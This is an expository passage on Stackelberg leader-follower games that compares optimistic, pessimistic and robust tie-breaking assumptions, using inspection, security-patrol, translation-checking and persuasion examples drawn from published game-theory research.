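| Approach | Inspection rate | Payoff if ties go her way | Payoff if ties go against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a payoff within 0.001 of L | 10.1% | −0.101 | −0.101 |
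| Allow only whole percentages | 11% | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Treat the limit as an equilibrium | 10% | −0.1 | −9.6 |

L is a supremum, so for any ε > 0 some scheme comes within ε of it. An overseer willing to give up ε therefore always has an acceptable scheme, even if the best-reply set is not lower semicontinuous. Parra and Salas use such approximate solutions and specify that the tolerance applies only to the leader's objective. The follower must still solve his own problem exactly, so the overseer isn't assuming that the follower is careless.

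What she gives up is a definite recommendation. Every rate above 10% and up to 10.1% is within 0.001 of L, and she has to choose ε herself. Her choice has more effect on the inspectee's incentive than on her own payoff. At a rate of 0.1 + ε, he loses 10ε by cheating. He loses 0.1 if ε is 0.01, but only 0.001 if ε is 0.0001, which he may not even notice. (Another option is to suppose that the agent may take any near-best reply, which restores existence under suitable conditions but changes the model of the agent.)

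If the overseer must choose from a finite list of schemes, one of them must have the highest pessimistic payoff. How much the overseer loses by being limited to the list depends on how coarse it is. With whole percentages, the inspector loses only 0.01 compared with L, and the owner of the shed, office and vault also gets close to her own limit. But if the owner can use only multiples of 10%, she has to guard the shed with probability 0.2 and the office and vault with probability 0.4 each, which raises her expected loss from 0.68 to 0.8.

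A finite list of schemes always contains a best one, but that scheme may give the inspectee only a weak incentive to comply. Suppose he lost 9.01 instead of 9 when caught. He would be indifferent at an inspection rate of about 9.99%, so the inspector's best whole percentage would now be 10%. At that rate, he would lose only 0.001 on average by cheating. A finer list makes such near-ties more likely because it lets the inspector choose a rate closer to the one at which he is indifferent.

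The equilibrium approach keeps the 10% rate. Subgame perfection lets the agent break different ties in different ways. Caruso and colleagues (2026) prove that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists for one leader and several followers if the action sets are compact, the payoffs are continuous and some further conditions hold, mainly on convexity. They also show that a scheme and a reply are an equilibrium outcome exactly when the reply is a best reply and the leader's payoff is at least L and at most H. Von Stengel and Zamir had earlier shown that the leader's equilibrium payoffs fill the interval from L to H when she commits to a mixed strategy in a finite two-player game.

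To see why, take any scheme and a best reply to it that together give the overseer at least L. Suppose the agent plans to make that reply to that scheme, and to answer every other scheme with whichever of his best replies is worst for her. Every other scheme then gives her at most L, so she has no reason to switch.

In one example from Caruso and colleagues, the leader chooses P or Q, and the followers then play one of two equilibria. P gives the leader 0 or 2, depending on the equilibrium, and Q gives her 1 or 3. A pessimist would choose Q and expect 1, which is L, and an optimist would choose Q and expect 3, which is H. But choosing P and getting 2 is also an equilibrium outcome, because the followers may plan to give her only 1 if she chooses Q. The theorem excludes only the outcome where she chooses P and gets 0.

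The pair that Deepan and colleagues find in the limit gives the overseer exactly L, so it too meets this test. She can therefore receive the pessimistic value in equilibrium, even when no scheme guarantees it. This is useful to a theorist who wants to assign a solution to every game, but it gives up the protection that made pessimism attractive. The agent is now hostile at ties the overseer avoids and cooperative at the one she chooses, although nothing in his payoffs explains the difference.

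### When the missing best scheme matters

An overseer who chooses a scheme only once loses little when no best scheme exists. The inspector can publish 11%, knowing that no other scheme could guarantee her even 0.01 more.

Non-existence is more of a problem for theorists, because they can't begin a proof by taking the overseer's best scheme if there isn't one. They have to work with L or with nearly optimal schemes instead. It is also a problem for any procedure that keeps improving a scheme. For example, an inspector who starts at 20% and repeatedly halves the excess over 10% improves the scheme at every step but never reaches a best one.

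| Halvings | Inspection rate | Inspector's payoff | Inspectee's loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 15% | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.625% | −0.10625 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 10.0098% | −0.100098 | 0.00098 |

Each halving raises her payoff, so she would never stop if she continued until there was nothing left to gain. The first halving gains her 0.05 and the tenth less than 0.0001, but each one halves the inspectee's reason to comply. After fifty-odd halvings, a computer using standard double-precision numbers would round the rate to its stored value for 10%, where a pessimist expects a payoff of −9.6.

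The approximation method that Parra and Salas propose for pessimistic problems can lead to the same result. It finds increasingly accurate solutions to problems that are increasingly close to the original, and returns a scheme to which these solutions converge. They prove that this scheme is a best one if the worst-case cost never jumps up at a limit. In the inspection game the cost does jump, and the method would return 10%.

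Parra and Salas add that a practical version would need stopping rules. When the limit is a harmful tie, the stopping rule determines how strong a reason the agent has to comply, so it should not be chosen for numerical convenience. The overseer can decide in advance how much the agent must lose by departing from the intended action, then find the best scheme that meets this requirement. If the inspector requires the inspectee to lose at least 0.1 by cheating, her best rate is 11%, the lowest that meets the requirement.

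## What the pessimistic assumption costs the overseer

In the inspection game, a pessimistic inspector loses almost nothing, because inspecting at a rate slightly above 10% gets her nearly everything an optimist could hope for. Other overseers lose much more. The loss is H − L, and it depends on whether the overseer can make the reply she wants the agent's only best reply.

### The payoffs between L and H

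*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that in generic games the interval of equilibrium payoffs from L to H shrinks to a single point. A later version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), gives a complete analysis that includes games with coincidences in their payoffs.

The agent can sustain any outcome worth at least L to the overseer by planning to break ties against her under every other scheme. To prove that he can sustain every payoff between L and H, it remains to show that each one comes from some scheme and some best reply to it. One such pair gives H and another gives exactly L. Suppose the overseer's scheme moves in a straight line from the first to the second. Wherever the agent's best reply changes along the way, he is indifferent between the old reply and the new one, so he can shift his odds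 gradually from one to the other. The overseer's payoff then changes continuously from H to L, passing through every value in between.

Von Stengel and Zamir compare this interval with the overseer's payoffs when both parties move at once, and find that, as a set, her payoffs with commitment are at least as high. In a generic game the interval is a single number, so even a pessimist does at least as well by committing as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. For example, the inspector gets −0.1 with commitment and −2 without it.

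### Breaking a tie at almost no cost

An action is inducible if it is the agent's only best reply to at least one available scheme. For the owner of the shed, office and vault, a break-in at the shed is inducible. She can leave the shed unguarded and split the guard's time equally between the other two buildings, so that the intruder expects to gain 1 at the shed and 1/2 at either of the others. This scheme is poor on its own, since she loses 1 for certain, but mixing a small amount of it into the scheme she would like to use makes an otherwise indifferent intruder strictly prefer the shed.

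If she follows her optimistic scheme, which guards all three equally, 96% of the time and leaves the shed unguarded the other 4%, she guards the shed with probability 0.32 and each of the others with probability 0.34. The intruder then strictly prefers the shed, and her expected loss rises by only about 0.013.

The same step works in general. Let *a* be a best reply to the scheme *x*, perhaps tied with others, and let *y* be a scheme to which *a* is the only best reply. Let *z* be the mixture that follows *x* with probability 1 − ε and *y* with probability ε. For any other action *b*, the agent's expected payoffs satisfy

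V(z, a) − V(z, b) = (1 − ε)[V(x, a) − V(x, b)] + ε[V(y, a) − V(y, b)]

The first bracket is zero or more because *a* is a best reply to *x*, and the second is positive because *a* is strictly best at *y*. So *a* is the only best reply to *z*, however small ε is. The overseer gets (1 − ε)U(x, a) + εU(y, a), which approaches U(x, a) as ε shrinks. (The agent's reason to choose *a* shrinks too, so a margin of a fixed size has a definite price.)

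A pessimist can therefore get as close as she likes to the highest payoff available in R(*a*), the set of schemes to which *a* is a best reply, as long as *a* is inducible. Let I be the set of inducible actions. If no two actions always give the agent the same payoff, von Stengel and Zamir's formulas for the two values are

L = max over a in I of [ max over x in R(a) of U(x, a) ]

H = max over a in A of [ max over x in R(a) of U(x, a) ]

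where H ignores actions that are never a best reply. The formulas differ only in the list of actions they cover.

Mixing shows that the pessimist can approach the first of these values. She can't exceed it, because the best replies to every scheme include an inducible action. If *a* is not inducible, then some other action ties with it at every scheme in R(*a*). Each tie is an equation the scheme has to satisfy, so R(*a*) is flat, like a line drawn on a square. Finitely many flat sets can't fill the space around any scheme *x*, so only inducible actions are best at some schemes arbitrarily close to *x*. One of these actions must be a best reply to schemes ever closer to *x*, and therefore to *x* itself. A pessimist who chooses *x* expects no more than that action would give her.

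### Why the cost is zero in generic games

Each of the agent's actions has a largest margin, which is the most by which any of the overseer's schemes can make that action better for the agent than his best alternative. If the largest margin is positive, the action is inducible. If it is negative, the action is never a best reply and matters to neither an optimist nor a pessimist. L and H can differ only if some action has a largest margin of exactly zero, so that it is a best reply to some scheme but never the only one.

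Adding a constant to everything the agent earns from an action raises the action's largest margin by the same constant. With all other payoffs fixed, only one value of the constant makes that margin zero, so if payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the margin has probability zero of being zero. So with probability one, every action that is ever a best reply is inducible, the two formulas cover the same actions, and L equals H.

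Von Stengel and Zamir's result, as Bulinski and colleagues restate it, is that L equals H on a dense set of games, so any given game has games arbitrarily close to it where L equals H. Density alone would not make such games common. Fractions are dense among the real numbers, for example, but a randomly drawn real number is almost never a fraction. Bulinski and colleagues add that L also equals H for all games outside a set of measure zero, although they found no reference that says so explicitly.

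### When no small change breaks the tie

Two choices can have equal payoffs for ordinary reasons. Suppose a client can check every page of a translation or none of it, and the translator can be careful or careless. If the client checks every page, she sends back each error, and the translator spends exactly as long correcting the errors as he saved by being careless.

| | Translator is careful | Translator is careless |
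|---|---|---|
| Client checks every page | client 9, translator 0 | client 3, translator 0 |
| Client checks nothing | client 10, translator 0 | client 5, translator 1 |

If the client checks with probability *p*, carelessness is worth 1 − *p* to the translator and care is worth 0. He is willing to be careful only when *p* is 1, and even then he is indifferent. The inspector could break the tie in her case by inspecting slightly more often, but the client can't do the same because she is already checking everything. Care is weakly dominated for the translator, meaning that carelessness is never worse for him and is sometimes better.

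An optimistic overseer checks every page and expects 9. A pessimistic one expects 3 from that scheme and 5 − 2*p* from any other, so she checks nothing and gets 5. Pessimism therefore lowers her payoff by 4. Her equilibrium payoffs range from 5 to 9. She averages 7, for instance, if she checks every page and the agent is careful two times in three.

If the contract also let the client charge 0.1 for work that failed a check, the translator would do strictly better by being careful whenever *p* exceeded 10/11. The optimistic and pessimistic values would then both be about 9.09, so the charge would be worth about 4 to a pessimistic client. If corrections instead took slightly less time than the translator saved by being careless, he would never be careful, and even an optimistic client would get only 5.

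The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic payoffs also remains when two actions are identical to the agent but not to the overseer. Suppose a manager can post her only helper at the north or south door of a depot. A driver leaves a delivery at one of the doors and doesn't care which, or whether anyone is there to meet him. The manager gains 4 if the helper is at the door the driver uses and nothing otherwise. An optimist posts the helper at either door, assumes that the driver will choose the same one, and expects 4. A pessimist chooses the helper's door at random, with equal odds, and expects 2 whatever the driver does. Randomizing protects her against the driver's choice but doesn't influence it, whereas the inspector's odds did influence the inspectee.

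To cover such cases, let E(*a*) be the set of actions that give the agent the same payoff as *a* under every scheme, including *a* itself. Count *a* as inducible if some scheme makes the actions in E(*a*) his only best replies. The overseer can steer the agent to this group but not within it, so

L = max over a in I of { max over x in R(a) of [ min over b in E(a) of U(x, b) ] }

Both kinds of tie also arise when the overseer controls what the agent knows. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) studies a sender who commits to a way of producing evidence and a receiver who sees the evidence and acts. The sender's equilibrium payoffs again form an interval, from what she can secure if the receiver breaks ties against her to what she can get if he breaks them in her favour. In finite models, the interval is a single point if every action that is optimal for the receiver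 at some belief is the only optimal action at some other belief, which is the inducibility condition with beliefs in place of schemes.

The example extends a well-known one about a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.25, and the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal. She can commit to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in three. Half of all defendants are then incriminated, and half of those are guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. If he convicts them, the prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.5. She can make him strictly prefer to convict by choosing an investigation that incriminates slightly fewer innocent people, which reduces her expected payoff only slightly.

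Lipnowski and colleagues then give the judge two sentences to choose from, life imprisonment and death. He is indifferent between them, but the prosecutor gets 1 from the first and −1 from the second. Stronger evidence of guilt doesn't make him prefer one to the other. If he breaks the tie in her favour, she still expects 0.5. If he breaks it against her, the same investigation gives her an expected −0.5, so her best choice is to reveal nothing, in which case the judge always acquits and she gets 0.

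### When the overseer wants the agent to mix

The formulas for L and H assume that the overseer cares only about her expected payoff, so she never gains more from a mixture of the agent's tied replies than from the best of them. An overseer who dislikes risk may prefer the mixture to any single reply. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies games in which payoffs also depend on an uncertain environment and each party evaluates that uncertainty by its own attitude to risk.

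In one of Sinha's examples, two states of the world are equally likely. If the agent chooses action *a* with probability *q* and action *b* otherwise, the overseer receives *q* in the first state and 1 − *q* in the second. She values a prospect at its mean minus its average shortfall below the mean. If the agent always chooses *a*, she receives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The mean is 1/2 and the average shortfall is 1/4, so she values this prospect at 1/4. If he chooses each action with probability 1/2, she receives 1/2 in both states, so there is no shortfall and she values the prospect at 1/2.

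The agent is willing to mix *a* and *b* under only one scheme, where he is indifferent among all mixtures. Under every other scheme he chooses *a* or *b* for certain. Both of these replies are inducible, but the even mixture is not, and no nearby scheme approximates it. Therefore H is 1/2 and L is 1/4.

Sinha gives two conditions that together remove the problem. First, the agent strictly gains by mixing two equally good replies whose payoffs vary differently across the states. Second, no two different mixtures that could both be optimal give him the same payoff in every state. The agent then has a single best reply to every scheme, and that reply changes continuously with the scheme, so the optimistic scheme is safe to announce.

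### Patrols that cannot skip a stop

Limited resources can also stop an overseer from inducing the reply she wants. In a security game, for example, a defender spreads a few patrols over many targets, and an attacker then picks one target. Researchers have commonly assumed that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, reasoning that she could induce that choice by slightly changing how she allocates her patrols. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games*, showed with a four-target example that such a change may not exist. They developed the theory in a longer paper, *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018).

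The defender has one team, which can run one of four patrols. Patrol A guards targets 1 and 2, B guards only target 3, C guards only target 4, and D guards targets 2, 3 and 4. The defender loses nothing if the attacker strikes a guarded target. The other payoffs are as follows.

| Target | Attacker, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Patrols that guard it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
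| 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | A, D |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | −2 | B, D |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | C, D |

The defender would like the attacker to choose target 2, where a successful attack does the least damage. In her optimistic scheme, she runs A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Every target is then guarded one time in three, and the attacker expects 0 from each. If he chooses target 2, the defender expects −0.5 × 2/3 = −1/3.

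To break this tie, she would have to make target 2 more attractive than all the others. Running A less often reduces the protection of targets 1 and 2 equally, but the attacker gains twice as much from the reduction at target 1. Running A more often protects target 2 better and leaves less time for targets 3 and 4.

No other scheme works either. Suppose the attacker chooses target 1 with probability 2/3 and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/6 each. He expects −2 against patrol A, 1 against B or C, and 0 against D. Target 2 gives him the same payoffs against A, B and C, but −2 against D. This lottery is never worse for him than target 2, so under any scheme at least one of the other three targets is at least as good. Target 2 is weakly dominated, like the translator's care, but by a mixture of other actions instead of a single one.

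If the defender stays close to her optimistic scheme, she does best by running A slightly less often and B and C slightly more. The attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and she gets just under −2/3. She can do better with a quite different scheme. If she runs A and D half the time each, target 2 is always guarded and targets 1, 3 and 4 are each guarded half the time, so the attacker is indifferent among those three. If she instead runs A 49% of the time and D 51%, target 1 becomes his only best reply and she gets −0.51. She can approach −1/2 by moving closer to an even split, and no scheme guarantees her more than that.

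| Scheme | If the tie goes her way | What nearby schemes can secure | If the tie goes against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, 1/3 each | −1/3 | −2/3 | −4/3 |
| A and D, 1/2 each | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

The defender's payoff is −1/3 under the optimistic assumption (H) and −1/2 under the pessimistic assumption (L), a difference of 1/6. If she chose the optimistic scheme and then adjusted it slightly for safety, she would get 1/6 less than L, because she would have started from the wrong scheme.

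Suppose now that the team could skip any stop on its route. If it ran A and D half the time each and skipped target 2 on one patrol in three, every target would be worth −1 to the attacker, and the defender would expect −1/6 if the attacker chose target 2. By skipping target 2 slightly more often, she could make it his only best reply, because this would raise his payoff from target 2 without changing his payoff from any other target. The fixed routes prevented her from doing that. An overseer loses almost nothing by being pessimistic if she can strengthen the incentive for the intended action alone. She loses much more if every way of strengthening that incentive helps a rival action at least as much.

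Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, an optimistic solution loses nothing in the pessimistic case, provided that the target the attacker is supposed to choose already has some protection. This is because the defender can withdraw a little of that protection without changing the protection of any other target. They caution that defenders don't always have this flexibility. Air marshals assigned to a row of connecting flights can't skip one, and a unit that protects everything within a certain radius can't exclude just one site in that area.

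An optimistic forecast can also distort decisions about what to buy. Suppose the defender in the four-target example could instead have a team that guards one target of its choice each day. Guo and colleagues calculate that the team's best scheme guards target 2 with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 4/15. The attacker is again indifferent among all four, but the defender can now shift a little protection from target 2 to the rest and so secure almost −0.4. The optimistic forecast for the team with fixed patrols is higher, at −1/3, but the defender can secure only about −1/2 with that team.

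### The inducible equilibrium

Guo and colleagues define a scheme's utility guarantee as the highest utility the defender can secure, or approach as closely as she likes, with schemes arbitrarily close to it when ties go against her. In the four-target example, the optimistic scheme has a utility guarantee of −2/3. An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium pairs a scheme that has the highest utility guarantee with the attack the defender can induce near that scheme. In this example, the equilibrium is an even split between A and D, with an attack on target 1.

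Such an equilibrium always exists, even in games where a pessimist has no best scheme. For each inducible target, the schemes to which it is a best reply form a closed and bounded set. The defender's payoff is continuous on that set, so the payoff reaches a maximum there. There are finitely many inducible targets, so one of these maxima is the highest. If several targets are identical for the attacker, Guo and colleagues treat them as one and assume that he picks the one worst for the defender. The resulting value is L.

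The equilibrium exists because it assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour among targets where she could induce an attack. She should use a scheme close to the equilibrium one, but not that exact scheme. If she announces the even split itself, the attacker can choose target 3 or 4 at no loss, in which case she gets −1.

The defender can test whether a target is inducible by computing its largest margin with linear programming and checking whether that margin is positive. If the defender removes the targets that fail this test and solves the remaining game under the optimistic assumption, the result is an inducible equilibrium. Guo and colleagues found that, in games with 50 to 400 targets, this took almost the same computing effort as finding the ordinary optimistic solution.

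The difference between the two solutions can be large. In one family of games with a single patrol and *n* schedules, the optimistic scheme guarantees a utility of only 1/(*n* − 1), or 0.01 with 101 schedules, while another scheme guarantees 1/2.

### How often the gap opens in random games

Guo and colleagues also generated random security games, with rewards drawn from the whole numbers 0 to 5 and penalties from the whole numbers −5 to 0. Each schedule covered a fixed number of randomly chosen targets, and at least one schedule covered each target. In games with 100 targets and one patrol, between 15% and 30% of targets were inducible, and the share rose with the number of schedules and the number of targets per schedule.

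Guo and colleagues counted how often the optimistic scheme was overoptimistic, meaning that its promised utility exceeded its guaranteed utility, and how often it was suboptimal, meaning that another scheme had a higher guarantee. Both problems were common in 500 games with 200 targets, one patrol and 16 to 20 schedules. They chose these numbers to resemble port protection, where a coast guard has few boats and a limited choice of routes. They report exact percentages for ten larger settings, each with 400 to 800 targets, three or five patrols and 50 games.

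| | Lowest of the ten settings | Highest of the ten settings | All 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimistic | 18% | 38% | 25.4% |
| Suboptimal | 4% | 14% | 7.6% |

The optimistic assumption led to a wrong forecast much more often than to a worse choice of scheme. The optimistic scheme was overoptimistic in 127 of the 500 games and suboptimal in 38 of those. In the other 89, the forecast was too high, but no other scheme could have secured more. Every suboptimal scheme is also overoptimistic, because a scheme that can secure its full forecast secures H, and no scheme can secure more than H. (The conference version by Guo and colleagues gives 26% suboptimal for a setting where only 18% were overoptimistic, so the 26% must be a misprint.)

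These frequencies depend heavily on the payoffs being whole numbers. Fixed routes alone don't create a gap. Whatever the routes, raising the attacker's payoff from a target by the same amount whether or not it is guarded raises that target's largest margin by that amount. If his payoffs came from a continuous distribution, there would be zero probability that any target's largest margin was exactly zero, and none of the optimistic schemes would be overoptimistic. With whole numbers there are only 36 possible pairs of reward and penalty, so in a game with hundreds of targets many must share the same pair. Analysts who score real targets on a short scale would create similar coincidences.

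The coincidence can be hard to spot. In another example from Guo and colleagues, four targets all have different payoffs. One patrol guards targets 1, 2 and 3, and the other guards target 4. The attacker gains 1, 2 or 3 from the first three targets if they are unguarded and loses the same amount if they are guarded, so all three are worth 0 to him when the first patrol runs half the time. If it runs less often, he prefers target 3, and if it runs slightly more often, he prefers target 1. Target 2 is a best reply only at exactly one half. The defender gains 100 by stopping an attack on target 2 and loses nothing if one succeeds, so an optimist runs each patrol half the time and expects 50. Schemes close to this one can secure only about 0. No scheme secures more than about 8.8, which she can approach by running the first patrol with probability just above 9/14, so that the attacker chooses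 target 4.

If target 2 were worth 0.01 less to the attacker, guarded or not, he would never choose it, and the defender's optimistic value would fall to 8.8. If it were worth 0.01 more, it would be his only best reply when each patrol runs half the time, and the defender's pessimistic value would rise from 8.8 to about 50. L would then equal H, so pessimism about ties would not lower the defender's value. But no scheme could make targets 1 and 3 both worse for the attacker than target 2 by more than 0.01, and at an even split, his choosing either one would cut the defender's payoff from 50 to 0.

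## Near-ties and assumptions between the two extremes

A margin of 0.01 in favour of target 2 protects the defender only if the attacker makes no mistake worth 0.01 and she knows his payoffs to the same precision. An inspector who publishes a rate just above 10% needs similar precision. At 10.1%, the inspectee expects to lose 0.01 by cheating. If getting caught really costs him 8.9 rather than 9, he expects to gain 0.0001, so he cheats and she gets about −9.6 instead of the −0.101 she expected. He might also watch the inspections for a while and conclude that the rate is 9.9%, or not bother to work out which action is better when the difference is only 0.01.

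Bulinski and colleagues, who warn against staying too close to a tie, point to an existing definition that allows for such errors.

### Planning for near-best replies

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, cover all these errors with one number, δ. An action is a near-best reply if it costs the agent less than δ compared with his best action:

B_δ(x) = { a in A : V(x, a) > V(x, a′) − δ for every a′ in A }

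In a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the overseer chooses the scheme that serves her best when the agent takes whichever near-best reply is worst for her. Her guaranteed payoff is

G(δ) = max over x in X of [ min over a in B_δ(x) of U(x, a) ]

In the inspection game, when the inspection rate *p* is above 10%, cheating leaves the inspectee 10*p* − 1 worse off than complying. Cheating stops being a near-best reply once this loss reaches δ, so the lowest safe rate is (1 + δ)/10. With δ = 0.1, the inspector publishes 11% and gets −0.11. Protecting against errors of size δ lowers her payoff by only δ/10.

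To choose δ, she has to express the errors she fears in terms of the inspectee's payoffs. If he misreads the rate by one percentage point, his comparison of cheating with compliance shifts by 0.1. If each of her estimates of his payoffs may be off by up to ε, the comparison may be off by up to 2ε, because she may overrate one action and underrate the other. Gan and colleagues prove that an overseer who plans for δ + 2ε using the estimated payoffs is safe against replies within δ of the best under the true payoffs.

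They apply this to an overseer who has to learn both parties' payoffs from noisy trials. She tries every pair of actions often enough to estimate each payoff to within ε, then computes the robust scheme for δ + 2ε. With high probability, this scheme gives her at least G(δ + 4ε) − 2ε. The number of trials grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many.

### Why the inequality is strict

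At an inspection rate of 11%, the inspectee loses exactly δ = 0.1 by cheating. The definition counts only replies that lose the inspectee less than δ, so the inspector can ignore cheating and 11% is her best scheme. If the definition also counted replies that lose exactly δ, she would have to allow for cheating at 11%. She would want a slightly higher rate, and again there would be no best one.

Gan and colleagues make the point with a game in which the overseer has three actions.

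| | Agent's reply 1 | Agent's reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | overseer 0, agent −1 | overseer 0, agent 0 |
| Action 2 | overseer 0, agent −δ | overseer 1, agent 0 |
| Action 3 | overseer 0, agent 1 | overseer 0, agent 0 |

Under action 2, the agent loses exactly δ by choosing reply 1. If near-best replies are those that lose the agent strictly less than δ, reply 1 is excluded, so the overseer always plays action 2 and gets 1. If a loss of exactly δ also counts as near-best, reply 1 is included and action 2 guarantees her nothing. When δ is below 1, she can still exclude reply 1 by playing action 1 with a small probability ξ, which raises the agent's loss from reply 1 above δ and gives her 1 − ξ. She wants ξ to be as small as possible without being zero.

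With the strict inequality, a best scheme always exists. Take a sequence of schemes whose guarantees approach the supremum. The agent has finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these schemes have the same set of near-best replies, and some of those converge to a limiting scheme. Any action outside the set gives the agent at least δ less than his best action throughout the sequence, and therefore also in the limit. An action inside the set may drop out if its shortfall rises to exactly δ. The limiting scheme therefore adds no new near-best replies, so it attains the supremum. With exact ties, by contrast, a harmful reply can join the set at the limit.

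This makes the theorist's work easier more than it protects the inspector. Her payoff now drops suddenly at 11% instead of 10%, and an inspectee who would give up 0.1001 to cheat still leaves her with −9.56. She is safe only if his errors never exceed δ.

### What a margin costs

An overseer can make some actions much better for the agent than their alternatives and others only slightly better. Gan and colleagues take the largest margin by which the overseer can make each action better than its best alternative, and define the inducibility gap Δ as the smallest of these margins. In the inspection game, constant inspection makes compliance better than cheating by 9, and no inspection makes cheating better than compliance by 1, so Δ is 1.

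Their first theorem assumes that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. As δ grows, G(δ) falls or stays the same. It never exceeds the optimistic value H, and it never drops below the maximin value, which is the most the overseer can secure when the agent might do anything at all. If Δ is positive, G(δ) approaches H as δ approaches zero, and for every δ between 0 and Δ,

G(δ) ≥ H − δ/Δ

The proof mixes two schemes, as in the method for breaking exact ties. Let *x* be the optimistic scheme and *a* the reply the overseer hopes for, and let *y* be a scheme under which *a* is better for the agent than every alternative by at least Δ. The overseer follows *y* with probability δ/Δ and *x* otherwise. Under *x*, no action is better for the agent than *a*, so under the mixture *a* is better than every alternative by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, and no other action is near-best. The reply *a* gives the overseer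 H under *x* and at least 0 under *y*, so her payoff is at least (1 − δ/Δ)H. Since H is at most 1, she loses at most δ/Δ.

Each party's payoffs in the inspection game span 10 units. Rescaled to those units, the bound on the inspector's loss is 10δ when δ is below 1, a hundred times the true loss of δ/10. The bound is this loose partly because Δ here is the margin for cheating, although the inspector only needs to strengthen compliance, whose largest margin is 9. It also allows for a payoff of −10 whenever she follows *y*, but constant inspection of a compliant inspectee gives her −1, only 0.9 less than she gets at the tie. Following *y* with probability δ/9 therefore reduces her payoff by 0.9 × δ/9, or exactly δ/10.

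The same calculation determines how much the overseer gives up per unit of margin, which is the amount given up under *y* divided by the margin that *y* creates. If the owner of the shed, office and vault leaves the shed unguarded, her expected loss rises from 2/3 to 1 and the shed becomes better for the intruder by 1/2. She therefore gives up 2/3 per unit of margin, nearly seven times as much as the inspector. With δ = 0.1, she guards the shed with probability 0.267 and expects to lose 0.733.

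The theorem gives no such bound when δ is Δ or more, and the guarantee can then fall abruptly. If target 2 can never be ahead by more than 0.01, a defender who allows for errors of up to 0.02 can't rule out an attack on one of the other targets, and her guarantee falls from about 50 to at most about 8.8. When the intended action has a largest margin of zero, even the smallest positive δ is too large. For example, the client whose translator is at best indifferent about being careful has a guarantee of 5 for every small δ, although H is 9. But a low Δ does no harm if it comes from an action the overseer doesn't want.

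Sometimes an overseer does better to accept a near-tie than to remove it. In one family of games from Gan and colleagues, the overseer's favourite scheme leaves the agent indifferent between two replies. With suitable numbers, she gets 1 from one reply and 0.9 from the other, and making the agent prefer the first by a margin of 0.2 would reduce her payoff from 1 to 0.8. If she is planning for δ = 0.2, she does better to leave the tie in place and accept 0.9 in the worst case.

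### Small mistakes and rare mistakes

The definition limits the agent's loss from each action, not his average loss. The distinction makes no difference for exact best replies, because an optimal mixture contains only optimal actions. But an agent who randomises can keep his average loss small while occasionally choosing an action with a large loss.

An inspectee who may randomise but never gives up more than 0.1 on average can cheat every time if the inspection rate is 11%. At 20%, cheating lowers his average payoff by 1, so he can still cheat one time in ten, which would leave the inspector with an average payoff of −1.1. To protect herself against the worst such inspectee, she has to inspect about 41% of the time. He can then cheat about 3% of the time, and she gets about −0.67.

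The tolerance is 0.1 in both cases, but protection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.01 in one and 0.57 in the other. A rate of 11% is enough for an inspectee who overlooks small differences, but it may not be for one who usually chooses well and occasionally makes a serious mistake.

### How other schemes fare against near-best replies

An overseer can use the optimistic scheme or the maximin scheme without choosing δ, but Gan and colleagues show that both can fall short of the robust guarantee by 1/4 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. Their example works for any δ up to 1/2.

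| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | overseer 1, agent 1/2 | overseer 1/4, agent 1/2 | overseer 0, agent 0 |
| Action 2 | overseer 1/2, agent 1/2 | overseer 1/2, agent 1/2 | overseer 0, agent 0 |
| Action 3 | overseer 1/4, agent 1/2 | overseer 1/4, agent 1/2 | overseer 1/4, agent 1/2 |

The optimist chooses action 1, hoping for a payoff of 1, but gets 1/4 if the agent chooses reply 2. The maximin player fears reply 3 to actions 1 and 2, so she chooses action 3 and gets 1/4. The robust choice is action 2, which gives 1/2, because the agent would lose too much by choosing reply 3 to that action.

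Replies 1 and 2 are exactly tied for the agent whatever the overseer does, so this example doesn't separate robustness from ordinary pessimism. A pessimist who considered only exact ties would also choose action 2. The inspection game does separate them. With δ = 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Scheme | Inspection rate | If he replies optimally but breaks ties against her | If he may take any near-best action |
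|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10% | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| Pessimistic, within 0.001 of L | 10.1% | −0.101 | −9.596 |
| Robust | 11% | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Maximin | 100% | −1 | −1 |

The maximin inspector assumes that the inspectee will cheat at any inspection rate, so she inspects every time. She is safe, but pays about nine times as much as she needs to.

The robust scheme can be hard to compute in large games, and an overseer who pays the agent instead of inspecting him has to pay extra for the margin.

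### When the tolerance is in the computation

A numerical solver can create a near-tie because it accepts answers that violate the problem's conditions by less than some tolerance. Suppose a program computes the inspector's optimistic scheme and treats compliance as optimal if the inspectee could gain no more than a millionth by cheating. It would return a rate of 9.99999% and a forecast slightly better than −0.1. At that rate the inspectee strictly prefers to cheat, so even if he broke every tie in the inspector's favour, she would get −9.6.

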